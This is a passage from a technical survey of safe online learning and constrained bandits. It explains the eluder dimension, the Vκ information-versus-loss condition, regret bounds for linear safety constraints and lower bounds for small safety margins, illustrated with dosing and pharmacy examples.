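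The eluder dimension of a class C of yes-or-no rules always lies between log₂|C| and |C|−1. The lower bound follows from repeatedly choosing a point on which the remaining rules disagree and giving it the label that most of them assign. At least half of the rules remain after each step, so it takes at least log₂|C| steps before they all agree. Any infinite class therefore has an infinite eluder dimension, and for any horizon, an adversary can force a learner that never errs to abstain in every round.

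Classes of nearly the same size can have eluder dimensions at opposite ends of the range. Suppose a machine has 20 switches, some of which are connected, and it is live when an odd number of the connected ones are up. This class has 2²⁰ rules, one for each choice of connected switches. Li, Foster and colleagues show that its eluder dimension is at most 20, which equals log₂|C|. The class of single exceptions on the same switch positions has only one more rule, but its eluder dimension is 1,048,576.

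### Graded readings

With graded readings, a learner can do much better than the result for infinite classes suggests. The eluder dimension of a function class F at scale ε allows for small errors. It is the length of the longest sequence x₁, …, xₙ for which there are a reference function f⋆ and, for each i, a function fᵢ in the class with

|fᵢ(xᵢ) − f⋆(xᵢ)| > ε and Σ (fᵢ(xⱼ) − f⋆(xⱼ))² ≤ ε², summing over j < i.

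The definition then takes the length of the longest such sequence at any scale of ε or larger. Foster and Rakhlin describe this length as the number of times a new point can surprise a learner that has estimated f⋆ well on all the earlier ones. Sridharan and Yoo's regret bound relies on this version.

An example with one unknown rate shows how the measure behaves. Let toxicity be the dose times a rate between 0 and 1, with doses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let the reference rate be 0. A rate can fit the earlier doses but miss the new one by more than ε only if the square of the new dose exceeds the sum of the squares of the earlier ones. That sum therefore more than doubles with each new point. The first dose must be larger than ε and no dose can be larger than 1, so the sequence has at most about 2 + 2·log₂(1/ε) points. The limit is 15 points for ε = 0.01 and 28 for ε = 0.0001, so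 making ε a hundred times smaller raises the limit by only 13 points.

For linear functions of d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), and Li, Foster and colleagues give a matching lower bound. For a finite class F, it is at most |F|−1, the same bound as for yes-or-no rules, so it is at most 2 for the doctor's three dosing rules.

With two features, the star number is infinite if the learner sees only the yes-or-no labels that such linear functions produce. A straight line then separates safe from unsafe points. For any number of points on a circle, each point can be cut off from all the others by a line, so the points form a star set. The learner therefore has to check all of them, whereas it could extrapolate from a few if it saw the underlying values.

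Hanneke shows that a class has finite scaled eluder dimension at every scale exactly when, for any tolerance, finitely many functions approximate the whole class to within that tolerance at every point. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this result to avoid a separate assumption about how finely one can approximate the class.

### Is the eluder dimension too pessimistic?

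The eluder dimension can be enormous for classes that look simple. A single ReLU neuron outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff, then rises linearly. Toxicity could plausibly follow this shape. With d inputs and weights of size at most R, Li, Foster and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2). For d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is ten billion, while for linear functions of the same inputs the dimension is about 74, ignoring constant factors. The cause is again single exceptions. With a high enough cutoff, the neuron responds only to inputs very close to one direction, and a 20-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are far apart.

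Foster and Rakhlin call the eluder dimension "overly pessimistic" for this kind of class. When the reward is 1 minus the output of such a neuron, the eluder dimension still grows exponentially with d, but a method that weighs regret against information has regret that grows only polynomially. They trace the weakness to optimistic algorithms such as UCB, which play whatever action could still be the best.

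The "cheating code" example has 1,024 ordinary actions and 10 extra ones. Each extra action gives a reward of 0 or −1, depending on a different binary digit of the best action's number. A learner can therefore identify the best action by trying each extra action a few times. UCB never tries them because they cannot be the best action, and its regret grows like √(1,024·T).

How far this objection applies to safe learning depends on who chooses the situations. Suppose the true constraint is zero everywhere, so every action is safe, and each alternative is a neuron that becomes positive near one direction. If situations arrive from outside and the learner can only act or fall back, all readings elsewhere are exactly zero and give no information about the next direction. The lower bound for safe learners then applies in full, and ten billion is a real cost. A learner that chooses its own actions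 may be able to ignore most directions and do well near a few certified ones. But it can take an informative, low-reward action only if that action is certified.

In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) try to repair the measure by making it local. They study logistic models, in which the mean cost of an action is a sigmoid function of a weighted sum and S bounds the size of the weights. When the best action has a mean cost near e^(−S), regret should be low because that cost is so small. They prove that the ordinary eluder dimension can grow exponentially with S, which cancels this advantage. The rate they prove is very slow, however, because the exponent is the smaller of S and d−1, divided by 4,300.

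The localised eluder dimension uses only scales between ε and a small cap σ, so a competing rule counts only if its total excess loss on the earlier points is at most σ. This excludes rules that a learner would soon discard. If σ is small enough, the dimension is of order d·log(1/ε), with no exponential factor, and that factor also disappears from the part of the regret bound that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

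The factor moves to another part of the bound. The cap has to be of order e^(−S), and a learner needs a lot of data before its remaining rules fit that closely. The bound of Bakhtiari and colleagues therefore still includes, among other terms, 12·e^S, which is about 264,000 for S = 10. Since costs lie between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative for at least that many rounds. Moving the factor is worthwhile for ordinary regret over a very long run. A safe learner gains less from it, because a large fixed regret at the start dominates its total regret until the horizon is long.

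## A general condition for safe learning, and what happens when it fails

A small eluder dimension limits how often a new action can surprise the learner, but it doesn't ensure that the learner can safely play the actions it would learn from. Sridharan and Yoo therefore introduce a second quantity, Vκ, which compares the extra loss from playing a certified action with the information that action provides. If Vκ is never positive, their algorithm keeps every round safe and has low regret. If its average stays positive, they prove for a restricted setting that no safe learner can do well, however long it runs.

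### From a proposal to a certified action

The algorithm combines two subroutines, which Sridharan and Yoo call oracles because they assume a guarantee for each without fixing how it works.

The regression oracle predicts the constraint value of each action the learner plays. With high probability, its total squared error over all T rounds is at most R, which is of order log|F| for a finite class F and d·log T for linear functions of d features. The learning oracle receives a set of allowed actions in each round and picks one. Its regret is at most L against the best policy that stays inside the allowed set in every round.

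Each round has five steps.

1. A context arrives, and the learner keeps every rule whose total squared difference from the regression oracle's past predictions is at most R.
2. From these rules it computes the certified set and the possibly safe set.
3. The learning oracle proposes an action from the possibly safe set, or a probability distribution over several.
4. A mapping turns the proposal into a distribution over the certified set.
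5. The learner plays an action from that distribution and passes the outcome and the constraint reading to the oracles.

The proposals do nearly as well as the best safe policy but may be unsafe, so the learner plays only what the mapping returns.

The possibly safe set changes from round to round depending on the learner's past, so the learning oracle must work for any sequence of sets. Sridharan and Yoo prove that this need not make the oracle's task harder. The benchmark policy must stay inside every set, so there are fewer policies to compete with, and a standard bound for the unconstrained problem still applies. Their proof shows that a suitable oracle exists but doesn't construct one.

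The constraint readings can be yes-or-no answers instead of measurements, as long as the probability of a "yes" depends on the constraint value. Logistic regression can then serve as the regression oracle. A noisy answer can be more useful than an exact safe-or-unsafe label. The label reveals nothing new about a dose already certified as safe, but if the chance of a warning symptom rises with toxicity, how often the symptom occurs at that dose shows how close the dose is to the limit.

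### What a certified action costs and what it teaches

Sridharan and Yoo measure how informative an action is by its width, the largest difference between the values that any two remaining rules give it. If all the remaining rules agree on an action, its width is zero and a reading there can't eliminate any of them.

Suppose the learning oracle proposes a distribution p̃ over possibly safe actions. Then

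Vκ = min over p of { max over y of [E ℓ(a, x, y) − E ℓ(ã, x, y)] − κ · E width(a, x) }

Here p ranges over distributions on the certified set, a is a random action from p, and ã is a random action from p̃. The difference in square brackets is the extra loss from playing a instead of the proposed action ã, under the worst possible outcome y. The number κ sets how much extra loss one unit of information offsets.

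At the start of the dosing table, 10 mg is the only certified dose. Its toxicity is 3, 4 or 6 under the three rules, so its width is 3. Suppose the oracle proposes 20 mg, and the loss at 10 mg is 0.3 higher than at 20 mg. Then Vκ = 0.3 − 3κ, which is zero at κ = 0.1. With only exact safe-or-unsafe labels, the width would be zero, and Vκ would be 0.3 for every κ.

The pharmacy's referrals fit this accounting exactly. Let the constraint value of a referral be −1 for a harmless combination and −1/2 for a dangerous one, so that a referral is always safe and a noiseless reading reveals whether the combination is dangerous. With c = 1, referring a new combination instead of dispensing it has an extra loss of 1 and a width of 1/2, so Vκ is zero at κ = 2. Over 1,000 new combinations, κ times the total width is 2 × 1/2 × 1,000 = 1,000, which equals the extra loss from referring them all. If the pharmacist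 never reports back, a referral has the same constraint value under every rule, so its width is zero and Vκ is 1 whenever an unchecked combination arrives.

Vκ resembles the decision-estimation coefficient, which underlies the method Foster and Rakhlin describe for weighing regret against information. In safe learning, however, the learner can choose only from the certified set, which may contain no informative action, even one with high regret.

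### The regret bound

For any κ > 0, the algorithm with the best possible mapping satisfies, with probability at least 1−3δ,

Regret(T) ≤ Σₜ Vκ(t) + κ · min over α of [αT + 20·R·E(α)/α] + L + √(2T ln(1/δ))

where E(α) is the eluder dimension at scale α. The terms have the following roles:

- Σₜ Vκ(t) is the extra loss that information does not pay for.
- The term containing α limits the total information the learner can buy, and κ is the price per unit.
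- L is the learning oracle's regret, which would remain even if the learner knew the constraint.
- √(2T ln(1/δ)) allows for bad luck when the learner draws random actions.

The guarantee can fail in three ways, each with probability at most δ: the regression oracle may be too inaccurate, the learning oracle may miss its target, or the random draws may be unlucky. Only an inaccurate regression oracle can lead to an unsafe action, so all actions are safe with probability at least 1−δ.

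The term containing α comes from a limit on how many rounds can have a large width. Any two remaining rules are close to the regression oracle's predictions, so their squared differences on the actions played so far add up to at most 4R. If they still differ by more than ε at the next action, their squared differences must add up to more than ε² on any group of earlier actions that determines the new value to within ε. The earlier actions can therefore contain fewer than 4R/ε² non-overlapping groups of this kind. The eluder dimension limits how long a sequence can grow while each new action is still undetermined, so if too many rounds had widths above ε, their actions could be sorted into more groups than that. The width therefore exceeds ε in at most (4R/ε² + 1)·E(ε) rounds. Adding up the widths over all scales gives the expression in the bound.

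If the eluder dimension changes little with α, the best choice of α makes this term about 9κ√(R·E·T). Losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret can never exceed T, and the bound is uninformative while this term is larger than T. With κ = 2, R = 10 and E = 20, for example, that lasts until T reaches about 64,000. The number of rounds needed grows with the square of κ, so if κ is ten times as large, it takes a hundred times as many rounds to get a useful guarantee.

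The bound is simplest when some fixed κ keeps Vκ at or below zero in every round, because the first sum then adds nothing. With finitely many actions, Sridharan and Yoo prove that κ = 2/Δ₀ is large enough if some certified action has a width of at least Δ₀ whenever the certified and possibly safe sets differ. Their mapping plays the widest certified action until the two sets coincide and then follows the learning oracle. The learner does not need to know Δ₀, because in each round it can start from κ = √T and keep halving κ while Vκ stays negative, which gives a value within a factor of two of the smallest sufficient one.

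Such a gap also keeps the loss from learning the constraint from growing with √T. In the pharmacy, the width of a referral is either 1/2 or zero, so the limit on wide rounds caps the number of referrals made for information. This cap is fixed even with noisy reports, because R does not grow with T for a finite class.

### Linear constraints

With a linear constraint, the learner can stay safe and still gain information by taking a smaller step in the direction it wants to go. Actions are now vectors of d numbers, and action a is safe when f⋆·a ≤ b, where the learner knows b > 0 but not the weights f⋆. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) gives power networks as one motivating example. The operator adjusts demand while keeping the flow on each line within limits, and the effect of an adjustment depends on line parameters that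 the operator may not know.

Sridharan and Yoo assume that every available action of length at most b is safe, which implies that the weights have length at most 1. The zero action has constraint value 0, so its safety margin is b. Their mapping multiplies each proposed action by the largest factor γ ≤ 1 for which the result is certified safe.

Suppose the limit is b = 0.5, and the remaining rules give a proposal constraint values between 0.5 and 0.7. The proposal is possibly safe because the lowest value meets the limit. The learner can't certify it, though, because the highest value doesn't. Multiplying the action by γ = 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714 lowers the highest value to 0.5. If the loss changes by at most 1 between the zero action and the proposal, in proportion to the distance, the learner gives up at most 1 − 0.714 = 0.286. The width of the range shrinks by the same factor, from 0.2 to 0.143.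 The learner therefore gives up at most twice as much loss as it gains in information, so κ = 2 = 1/b makes Vκ at most zero.

With the same initial uncertainty of 0.2, a smaller margin makes information more expensive.

| Limit b | Range of values for the proposal | Factor γ | Loss given up, at most | Width at the played action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 2 |
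| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 |

The ratio of what the learner gives up to the width it obtains is 1/b in the worst case. If a proposal has width w, some remaining rule gives it a value of at most b, so none gives it more than b + w. Multiplying the proposal by b/(b+w) is therefore always enough to certify it. The learner then gives up w/(b+w) and obtains a width of bw/(b+w), a ratio of 1/b. If the lowest value is below b, the learner gets more information for the same sacrifice. For example, with values between 0.3 and 0.7 and b = 0.5, it gives up 0.286 and gets a width of 0.286. In general, κ also includes the size of the action set and how steeply the loss can change, which together are set to 1 in this example.

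Up to logarithms, R and the eluder dimension are both of order d for linear functions, so √(R·E·T) is of order d√T, and multiplying by κ = 1/b gives regret of order (d/b)√T. With m linear constraints and a separate reading for each, the bound grows by a factor of m. The result also extends to constraints that apply a known increasing curve to a linear function, provided that the curve's slope is at least some s > 0. κ then grows by a factor of at most 1/s.

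The learning oracle needs some care because the possibly safe set may not be convex, so an average of two possibly safe actions can be unsafe under every remaining rule. Suppose b = 0.5 and two rules remain, one limiting only the first coordinate and the other only the second. The actions (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5) are each safe under one rule, but their average (0.7, 0.7) is safe under neither. For linear losses, Sridharan and Yoo run gradient descent on the set of all averages of possibly safe actions, repeatedly moving in the direction that reduces the latest loss. They then write the resulting point as an average of at most d+1 possibly safe actions and propose one of these at random, which leaves the expected loss unchanged. The mapping then shrinks the proposed action until it is certified.

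Chaudhary and Kalathil had earlier obtained regret of order T^(2/3) by separating exploration from optimisation. Their method starts from a known safe action with a known margin and adds random perturbations small enough to stay within the limits. After T₀ rounds it estimates the weights, computes a certified set, and runs gradient descent inside that set for the remaining rounds. Ignoring constants, exploration adds about T₀ to the regret. The estimation error adds about 1/√T₀ in each later round, or about T/√T₀ in total. These two amounts are equal when T₀ = T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this means 10,000 rounds of exploration and another 10,000 units of regret from estimation error, whereas √T is 1,000.

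Scaling avoids a separate exploration phase because each round of optimisation also gives information about the constraint. Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2024), in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, independently use the same idea and also obtain regret of order √T, with the same factor of d/b up to logarithms. They scale a proposal down instead of moving it to the nearest certified action because scaling preserves the proposal's direction, so the reading reduces uncertainty in the direction the learner would currently choose.

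The explicit algorithm of Sridharan and Yoo requires linear losses, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues handle any convex loss with bounded slope. One version of their method has regret of order d√T but may need an impractical amount of computation. A faster version replaces the set of possibly safe actions with a slightly larger set made of 2d convex pieces, and its regret is of order d^(3/2)√T. In their small simulations, both versions had lower regret than Chaudhary and Kalathil's method. A method that only limits total violations had the lowest regret but violated the constraints substantially.

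### A certified set that cannot grow

The factor 1/b becomes infinite when the known safe action has no margin. In Sridharan and Yoo's example, the initial safe set is {0} and an action is safe when f⋆·a ≤ 0, with weights of length at most 1. The eluder dimension is still small, about 46 for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 ignoring constants, and good regression and learning oracles are available. But the zero action has width zero, so Vκ equals the full loss gap for every κ. The eluder dimension would be small enough if only the sum of the violations had to stay small.

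Randomising doesn't help here. Until the learner first plays a non-zero action, its readings are pure noise, so its choice of that action can't depend on f⋆. For any rule f, every action that is strictly safe under f is unsafe under the opposite rule −f. One can choose f so that the learner's first non-zero action almost surely has a non-zero value, and is therefore unsafe under either f or −f. Per-round safety allows an unsafe action with probability at most δ under each rule, so the probability that the learner ever plays a non-zero action is at most 2δ. If the zero action has loss 1/2 and the best action is safe and has loss 0, then with δ = 0.05 the learner's expected regret is at least 0.9 × 1/2 × T = 0.45T.

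The certified set can also grow for a while and then stop. This happens if we add a second drug to the dosing table with rule B true. The second drug is a tablet of fixed strength whose toxicity is either 5 or 15. The limit is still 10, and the first drug's toxicity gives no information about the tablet's. The doctor soon learns that 10 and 20 mg of the first drug are safe and 30 mg is not. Further readings then cannot extend the certified set. If the tablet is in fact safe and its loss is 0.3 lower than that of 20 mg, the doctor incurs an extra loss of 0.3 in every round.

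Sridharan and Yoo prove that every long-run failure results from a stuck set of this kind when there are no contexts, the losses are fixed and known, the constraint readings have normally distributed noise, and the eluder dimension is finite at every scale. They also assume that every unsafe action has the same loss as the best safe action, so 30 and 40 mg would have the tablet's loss. The best possibly safe action is then no better than the best safe one, so Vκ reflects only the difficulty of reaching good safe actions.

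Suppose that for some κ the average of Vκ over T rounds converges to at least c > 0. The proof then has five steps.

1. Vκ is the lowest value that any mapping can achieve, and information is never negative. Every mapping therefore has an average loss at least c above that of the best safe action.
2. No action that the learner ever certifies comes within c of the best safe one. If it did, a mapping could play it in every later round, because an action stays certified as the version space shrinks. The average extra loss would then fall below c, which contradicts step 1.
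3. Consider the mapping that always plays the widest certified action. Since the eluder dimension is finite and the regression error grows more slowly than T, the width can exceed any given ε only in a vanishing share of rounds. The learner eventually knows f⋆ to any accuracy on every action it certifies.
4. Let P⋆ contain every action that the learner certifies in any round. The rules that remain in the limit are those that agree with f⋆ on all of P⋆. Every action outside P⋆ is unsafe under at least one of them, since otherwise the learner would have certified it. In an infinite class, an action exactly at the safety limit can be an exception, but no learner can certify that action from noisy readings either.
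5. Now give any learner P⋆ as its initial safe set, which is at least as much as it could have learned. Readings inside P⋆ never distinguish the remaining rules, so the learner can't certify anything outside. Its regret is at least cT.

Conversely, if the average of Vκ converges to zero for some κ, and R and L grow slowly enough, the upper bound implies that regret grows more slowly than T. So in this setting, the long-run average of Vκ determines whether safe learning is possible.

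Step 5 assumes that a safe learner plays only certified actions, which is stricter than per-round safety. Suppose 20 untried actions all have loss 0, at most one of them is unsafe, and the only certified action has loss 1 and gives no information. With δ = 0.05, a learner can pick one of the 20 at random and play it in every round. Whichever rule is true, the probability of harm is at most 1/20, and the regret is zero. With δ = 0.01, the learner can do this with probability at most 0.2, so its expected regret can be as high as 0.8T. Randomising helps much less in the tablet example, because one of the rules not yet ruled out makes every action outside the certified set unsafe. The doctor can leave that set with probability at most δ, so expected regret is at least (1−δ) × 0.3 × T.

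### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes only the long run. In Step 3, the learner must determine f⋆ on the whole certified set, which the proof estimates at about 5·R·E(ε)/ε² rounds for accuracy ε. With R = 10, E = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 rounds. A class can also pass the test and still be very slow to learn. With reports from the pharmacist, κ = 2 keeps Vκ at or below zero whether the pharmacy handles two drug combinations or a million, but a million combinations can require a million referrals.

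*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) proves a lower bound on regret for any fixed number of rounds, T. In medical terms, its example has M equally common types of patient and a treatment that is harmful for at most one type. Treating gives a reward of 1 and the fallback gives 0. The safety rule is looser than per-round safety because it limits expected cost after randomisation, so the learner may, with probability 1/2, treat a patient of a type it has never tried. Even if no type is at risk, expected regret is at least (1/4 − δ/2)·min(T, M). With M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 225 once T reaches 1,000.

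The proof works like the pharmacy argument. In each round the learner learns about at most one new type, so it must remain cautious about most types for a number of rounds proportional to M. Regression is easy here, because the readings are noiseless and a rule that fits them makes no error on the past data. The logarithm of the number of rules is also small, about 7 for M = 1,000. A class that is easy to fit can therefore still require many rounds of caution to learn safely.

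Sridharan and Yoo's theorem assumes that the eluder dimension is finite and traces failure to Vκ, so it also doesn't show that regret must grow with the eluder dimension. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they suggest that the smaller star number might replace the eluder dimension, though they still expect some measure of the class to appear in the bound.

Replacing the eluder dimension with the star number doesn't work in general when an adversary orders the contexts. Dose limits are a counterexample. Their star number is 2, so the upper bound at T = N would grow only like √(N log N). But N safe prescriptions in ascending order force expected regret of at least (1−δ)·c·N, which exceeds that bound for large N, even if every refusal reveals whether the dose was safe. The replacement could still work for contexts that arrive at random, since the star number then limits how often a cautious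 learner falls back. The example of Hu and colleagues can't settle that question, because the eluder dimension and the star number both equal M there.

Hu and colleagues also prove an upper bound of order √T, up to logarithms, with no explicit eluder term. It requires that any mixture of two cost functions in the class also belongs to the class, and that relatively few functions approximate the whole class closely. They show that these conditions imply a small eluder dimension, which grows only like a power of log T at the relevant scale. Their single-exception class fails the conditions. Adding all mixtures of its rules raises the logarithm of the number of approximating functions from order log M to order M. The bound therefore still depends on the richness of the class, through the number of functions needed to approximate it.

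## Bandits with a known safe action

A small safety margin slows learning even when the class of rules is simple, because the learner has to explore by making small moves away from a known safe action, and noise hides the effects of small moves.

Stochastic bandits with linear rewards and costs are the standard model for studying safe exploration with a known safe action. Each action x is a vector of d numbers with expected reward θ·x and expected cost μ·x, and the learner knows neither θ nor μ. In each round it picks an action and sees a noisy reward, and usually a noisy cost, for that action alone. Per-round safety here means that every action the learner picks has expected cost at most τ, a known limit. Papers call this a stage-wise constraint. The learner starts with one known safe action x₀, which has cost c₀ and reward r₀, and the safety margin is τ − c₀. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

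### Exploring first

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) introduced Safe-LUCB, which separates exploration from optimisation. In the paper's setting, a single unknown vector μ determines both the loss, μ·x, and the constraint, μ·Bx ≤ τ, where B is a known matrix. The learner never sees the constraint value, but each observed loss gives it information about μ. The method has four steps.

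1. The learner knows that μ has length at most S, so any action for which Bx has length at most τ/S is safe whatever μ is. It plays random actions from this set for T′ rounds.
2. It estimates μ by least squares and computes a confidence region, which contains μ in every round with probability at least 1−δ.
3. It certifies the actions that are safe for every vector in the region.
4. In each later round it plays the certified action with the lowest loss under the most favourable vector in the region, and then updates the region.

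Step 4 applies UCB's optimism to the certified actions only. Without a constraint, the optimistic value of the chosen action is at least the true value of the best action, and the standard analysis relies on this. Here the certified set may not contain the best safe action, so the highest optimistic value in the set can be lower than that action's true value. Amani and colleagues call this shortfall the regret of safety. The random phase controls it by reducing the uncertainty about μ in every direction.

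The required length of that phase depends on the slack of the best safe action, which is the distance between its constraint value and the limit. If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, the learner can certify the best action for the rest of the run after a number of exploratory rounds proportional to (log T)/slack², and total regret is of order √T. If the slack is zero or unknown, the learner explores for about T^(2/3) rounds and has regret of the same order.

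Even the favourable case can require a lot of exploration. In a run of a million rounds, the formula of Amani and colleagues gives about 296,000 exploratory rounds for a slack of 0.1, when d = 2, τ = 0.5, δ = 0.05, and the noise level and the bounds on the actions, μ and B are all 1. Halving the slack to 0.05 quadruples that number, making it larger than the whole run. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the slack while exploring and stops exploring as soon as it can, but they don't prove a separate regret bound for it.

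Safe-LUCB's √T guarantee covers only problems in which the best action would be the same without the safety limit. The guarantee requires the best safe action to have slack, so any small move from it within the action set is still safe and cannot reduce the loss. Because the loss is linear and the action set is assumed to be convex, no other action in the set, safe or unsafe, can do better either. When the safety limit rules out a better action, Safe-LUCB guarantees only T^(2/3).

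### Exploring and optimising together

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, obtain regret of order √T whether or not the cost limit binds. Their learner observes cost separately from reward. Their method, LC-LUCB, has no exploratory phase and always plays the certified action with the highest optimistic reward. Because the best action may not be certified, LC-LUCB widens the confidence region for rewards by a factor of 1 + 2(1−r₀)/(τ−c₀) and leaves the region for costs unchanged.

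An example shows why this factor is enough. Suppose the margin is 0.1, the known action has reward 0.5, and the best safe action has reward 1 and a cost exactly at the limit. The learner may overestimate the best action's cost by 0.05 and add another 0.05 for caution, so that it treats the cost as 0.1 above the limit. It can still certify an equal blend of the best action and the known one as safe. The blend's true reward is 0.75, which is 0.25 below the best action's. The widening factor is 11, and the uncertainty about the blend's reward is at least half of 0.05, so the extra optimism adds at least 10 × 0.025 = 0.25. The learner's optimistic estimate of the blend's reward is therefore at least 1, the best action's true reward.

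The learner thus always plays something with an optimistic value at least as high as the best safe reward. If the true reward is lower, the difference comes from uncertainty, which the new reading reduces. Summing the uncertainty over all rounds gives regret of order

(1 + (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)) · d√T,

up to logarithms. With several constraints, the smallest margin replaces τ−c₀, and there is no factor for the number of constraints, unlike in the bound for Sridharan and Yoo's action-scaling method.

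The argument works only if the learner can choose the blends, so Pacchiano and colleagues assume that every action set contains the whole line segment from x₀ to each of its other actions. Doses or mixtures of treatments can satisfy this assumption, but the separate arms of an ordinary multi-armed bandit can't. They also study a looser constraint that limits only the average cost of a randomised choice. The learner may then pull an untested arm with a small probability, and its regret over K arms is of order (1 + (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀))·√(KT).

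### What a small margin costs

Part of the cost of a small margin is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any learner that respects the constraint, there is a problem on which its regret is at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1−r₀)/(21(τ−c₀)²).

The first term is a standard lower bound for linear bandits without a safety limit, and the second term comes from adding that limit. The theorem requires τ, c₀ and r₀ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, and T to be at least d−1 and at least 168e/(1−r₀) times the bound. The proof of the safety term also assumes at least four arms and r₀ ≥ 1/8. The table gives values for the smallest case that meets all these conditions, d = 4 and r₀ = 1/8.

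| Safety margin | Safety term | Theorem applies from about | Safety term is the larger until about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2,200 rounds | 3,800 rounds |
| 0.01 | 417 | 217,000 rounds | 38 million rounds |
| 0.001 | 41,667 | 22 million rounds | 380 billion rounds |

The theorem excludes r₀ = 0, and its proof doesn't cover two arms. If the same formula did apply with d = 2, r₀ = 0 and a margin of 0.01, it would give a safety term of about 476, which would be the larger term for nearly 200 million rounds.

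The proof compares two bandit problems that differ in only one cost. Each action assigns proportions to the arms, and its reward and cost are the averages of the arms' rewards and costs, weighted by those proportions. For a margin of 0.01 and a limit of 0.5, the arms are as follows.

| Arm | Reward | Cost in world 1 | Cost in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, known to be safe | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
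| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

In world 1, the best safe mixture is two thirds of arm 0 and one third of arm 1, with reward 0.417. In world 2, arm 3 is safe and should replace arm 0, which raises the reward to 0.667. Suppose some learner has regret below 417 in both worlds.

1. In world 1, a learner that gives arm 0 less than half the total weight loses at least 0.02 per round on average. To keep its regret below 417, it must give arm 0 at least half the weight in most runs.
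2. In world 2, a learner that gives arm 0 half the weight or more loses at least 0.19 per round, so it must almost always give it less than half.
3. The learner must therefore behave differently in the two worlds, and only readings that involve arm 3 can tell it which world it is in. The costs differ by 0.03, while the noise has standard deviation 1. In world 1, the total weight it gives arm 3 must therefore be worth at least 1/(9 × 0.01²), or about 1,100 full rounds, on average.
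4. Arm 3 takes up the same allowance for cost as arm 1 in world 1 but earns 0.5 less. Those 1,100 rounds lose about 556 in reward, which contradicts the assumption of regret below 417.

The constants here correct two slips in the printed proof that don't affect the theorem. Pacchiano and colleagues also let the learner draw one arm at random in the chosen proportions, so it sometimes pulls arm 1, whose own cost is over the limit. The same calculation works if the learner physically blends the arms instead.

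The safety term doesn't depend on how rich the class is. In the linear problem, it stays the same when dimensions are added and quadruples when the margin is halved. The proof needs only two rules, which one noiseless reading of arm 3 would distinguish. In the pharmacy, readings were already noiseless, and the losses came from having to eliminate a thousand separate rules. A small margin and a rich class are therefore separate reasons for a long start with large losses.

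The theorem leaves a large gap between the upper and lower bounds. At 217,000 rounds, regret of 417 is about 0.002 per round. The upper bound for LC-LUCB multiplies d√T by about 88 at every horizon when the margin is 0.01 and r₀ = 1/8. Pacchiano and colleagues leave open whether the inverse square of the margin is the right dependence in the lower bound. The inverse square also appears in their method for a learner that knows x₀ is safe but doesn't know c₀ or r₀. That learner first plays x₀ repeatedly to estimate them, which adds regret of order log(T/δ) times the larger of (1−r₀)/(τ−c₀)² and 1/(1−r₀).

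### Corners of the safe set

With more than one limit, the shape of the safe region matters too. In *The Impact of the Geometric Properties of the Constraint Set*, Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) study actions that produce several responses, such as the flows on the lines of a power network. The learner knows which combinations of responses are safe but not how its actions produce them.

Suppose the learner can predict a response to within a distance ρ. It can certify that a response is safe if the whole ball of radius ρ around it lies in the safe set. The responses it can certify form a smaller set inside the safe set. The sharpness of the safe set at ρ is the largest distance from any safe response to the nearest point of this smaller set, so the best safe response is at most that far from one the learner can certify.

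The sharpness of a disc is ρ. A right-angled corner raises it to 1.4ρ, because a ball can't reach the tip of the corner, and a 10-degree corner raises it to 11.5ρ. If the best response lies at the tip of a 10-degree corner, a prediction error of 0.01 can keep the learner 0.115 away from it.

Like Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Hutchinson and colleagues explores at random and then acts optimistically within the certified set. Its regret is of order T^(2/3) for every bounded convex set of possible safe responses with a non-empty interior, and sharper corners increase the constant. The exploratory phase must also reduce the prediction error below the radius of the largest ball that fits in the set. The number of rounds this takes grows with the inverse square of that radius, much as the safety term above grows with the inverse square of the margin.

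Some non-convex sets are harder. If the set narrows to a cusp whose width is proportional to the squared distance from the tip, the sharpness shrinks only like √ρ, and balancing the terms in the general regret bound gives a bound of order T^(4/5). If the set has an infinitely thin spike, no ball fits inside the spike, and a learner with noisy readings can never certify that a response at its end is safe. In a small simulation, Hutchinson and colleagues compared three sets with the same largest ball but different corners, and regret over 1,000 rounds depended on the sharpness.

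### Finding the best safe arm

In a clinical trial, the goal may be to identify the best treatment rather than to earn reward along the way. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* models a trial of d drugs, where drug i at dose a has expected effect aθᵢ and expected toxicity aμᵢ. Expected toxicity must not exceed τ, so the highest safe dose of drug i is τ/μᵢ, which has expected effect τθᵢ/μᵢ. The best drug is the one with the largest expected effect at its highest safe dose.

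Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best drug's safe effect and that of drug i, and mark the best drug with a star. If readings have noise with standard deviation 1 and the chance of naming the wrong drug is at most δ, the expected number of patients is at least

(2/3) · ln(1/(2.4δ)) · Σ (1 + θ⋆²/μ⋆² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²)/Δᵢ²,

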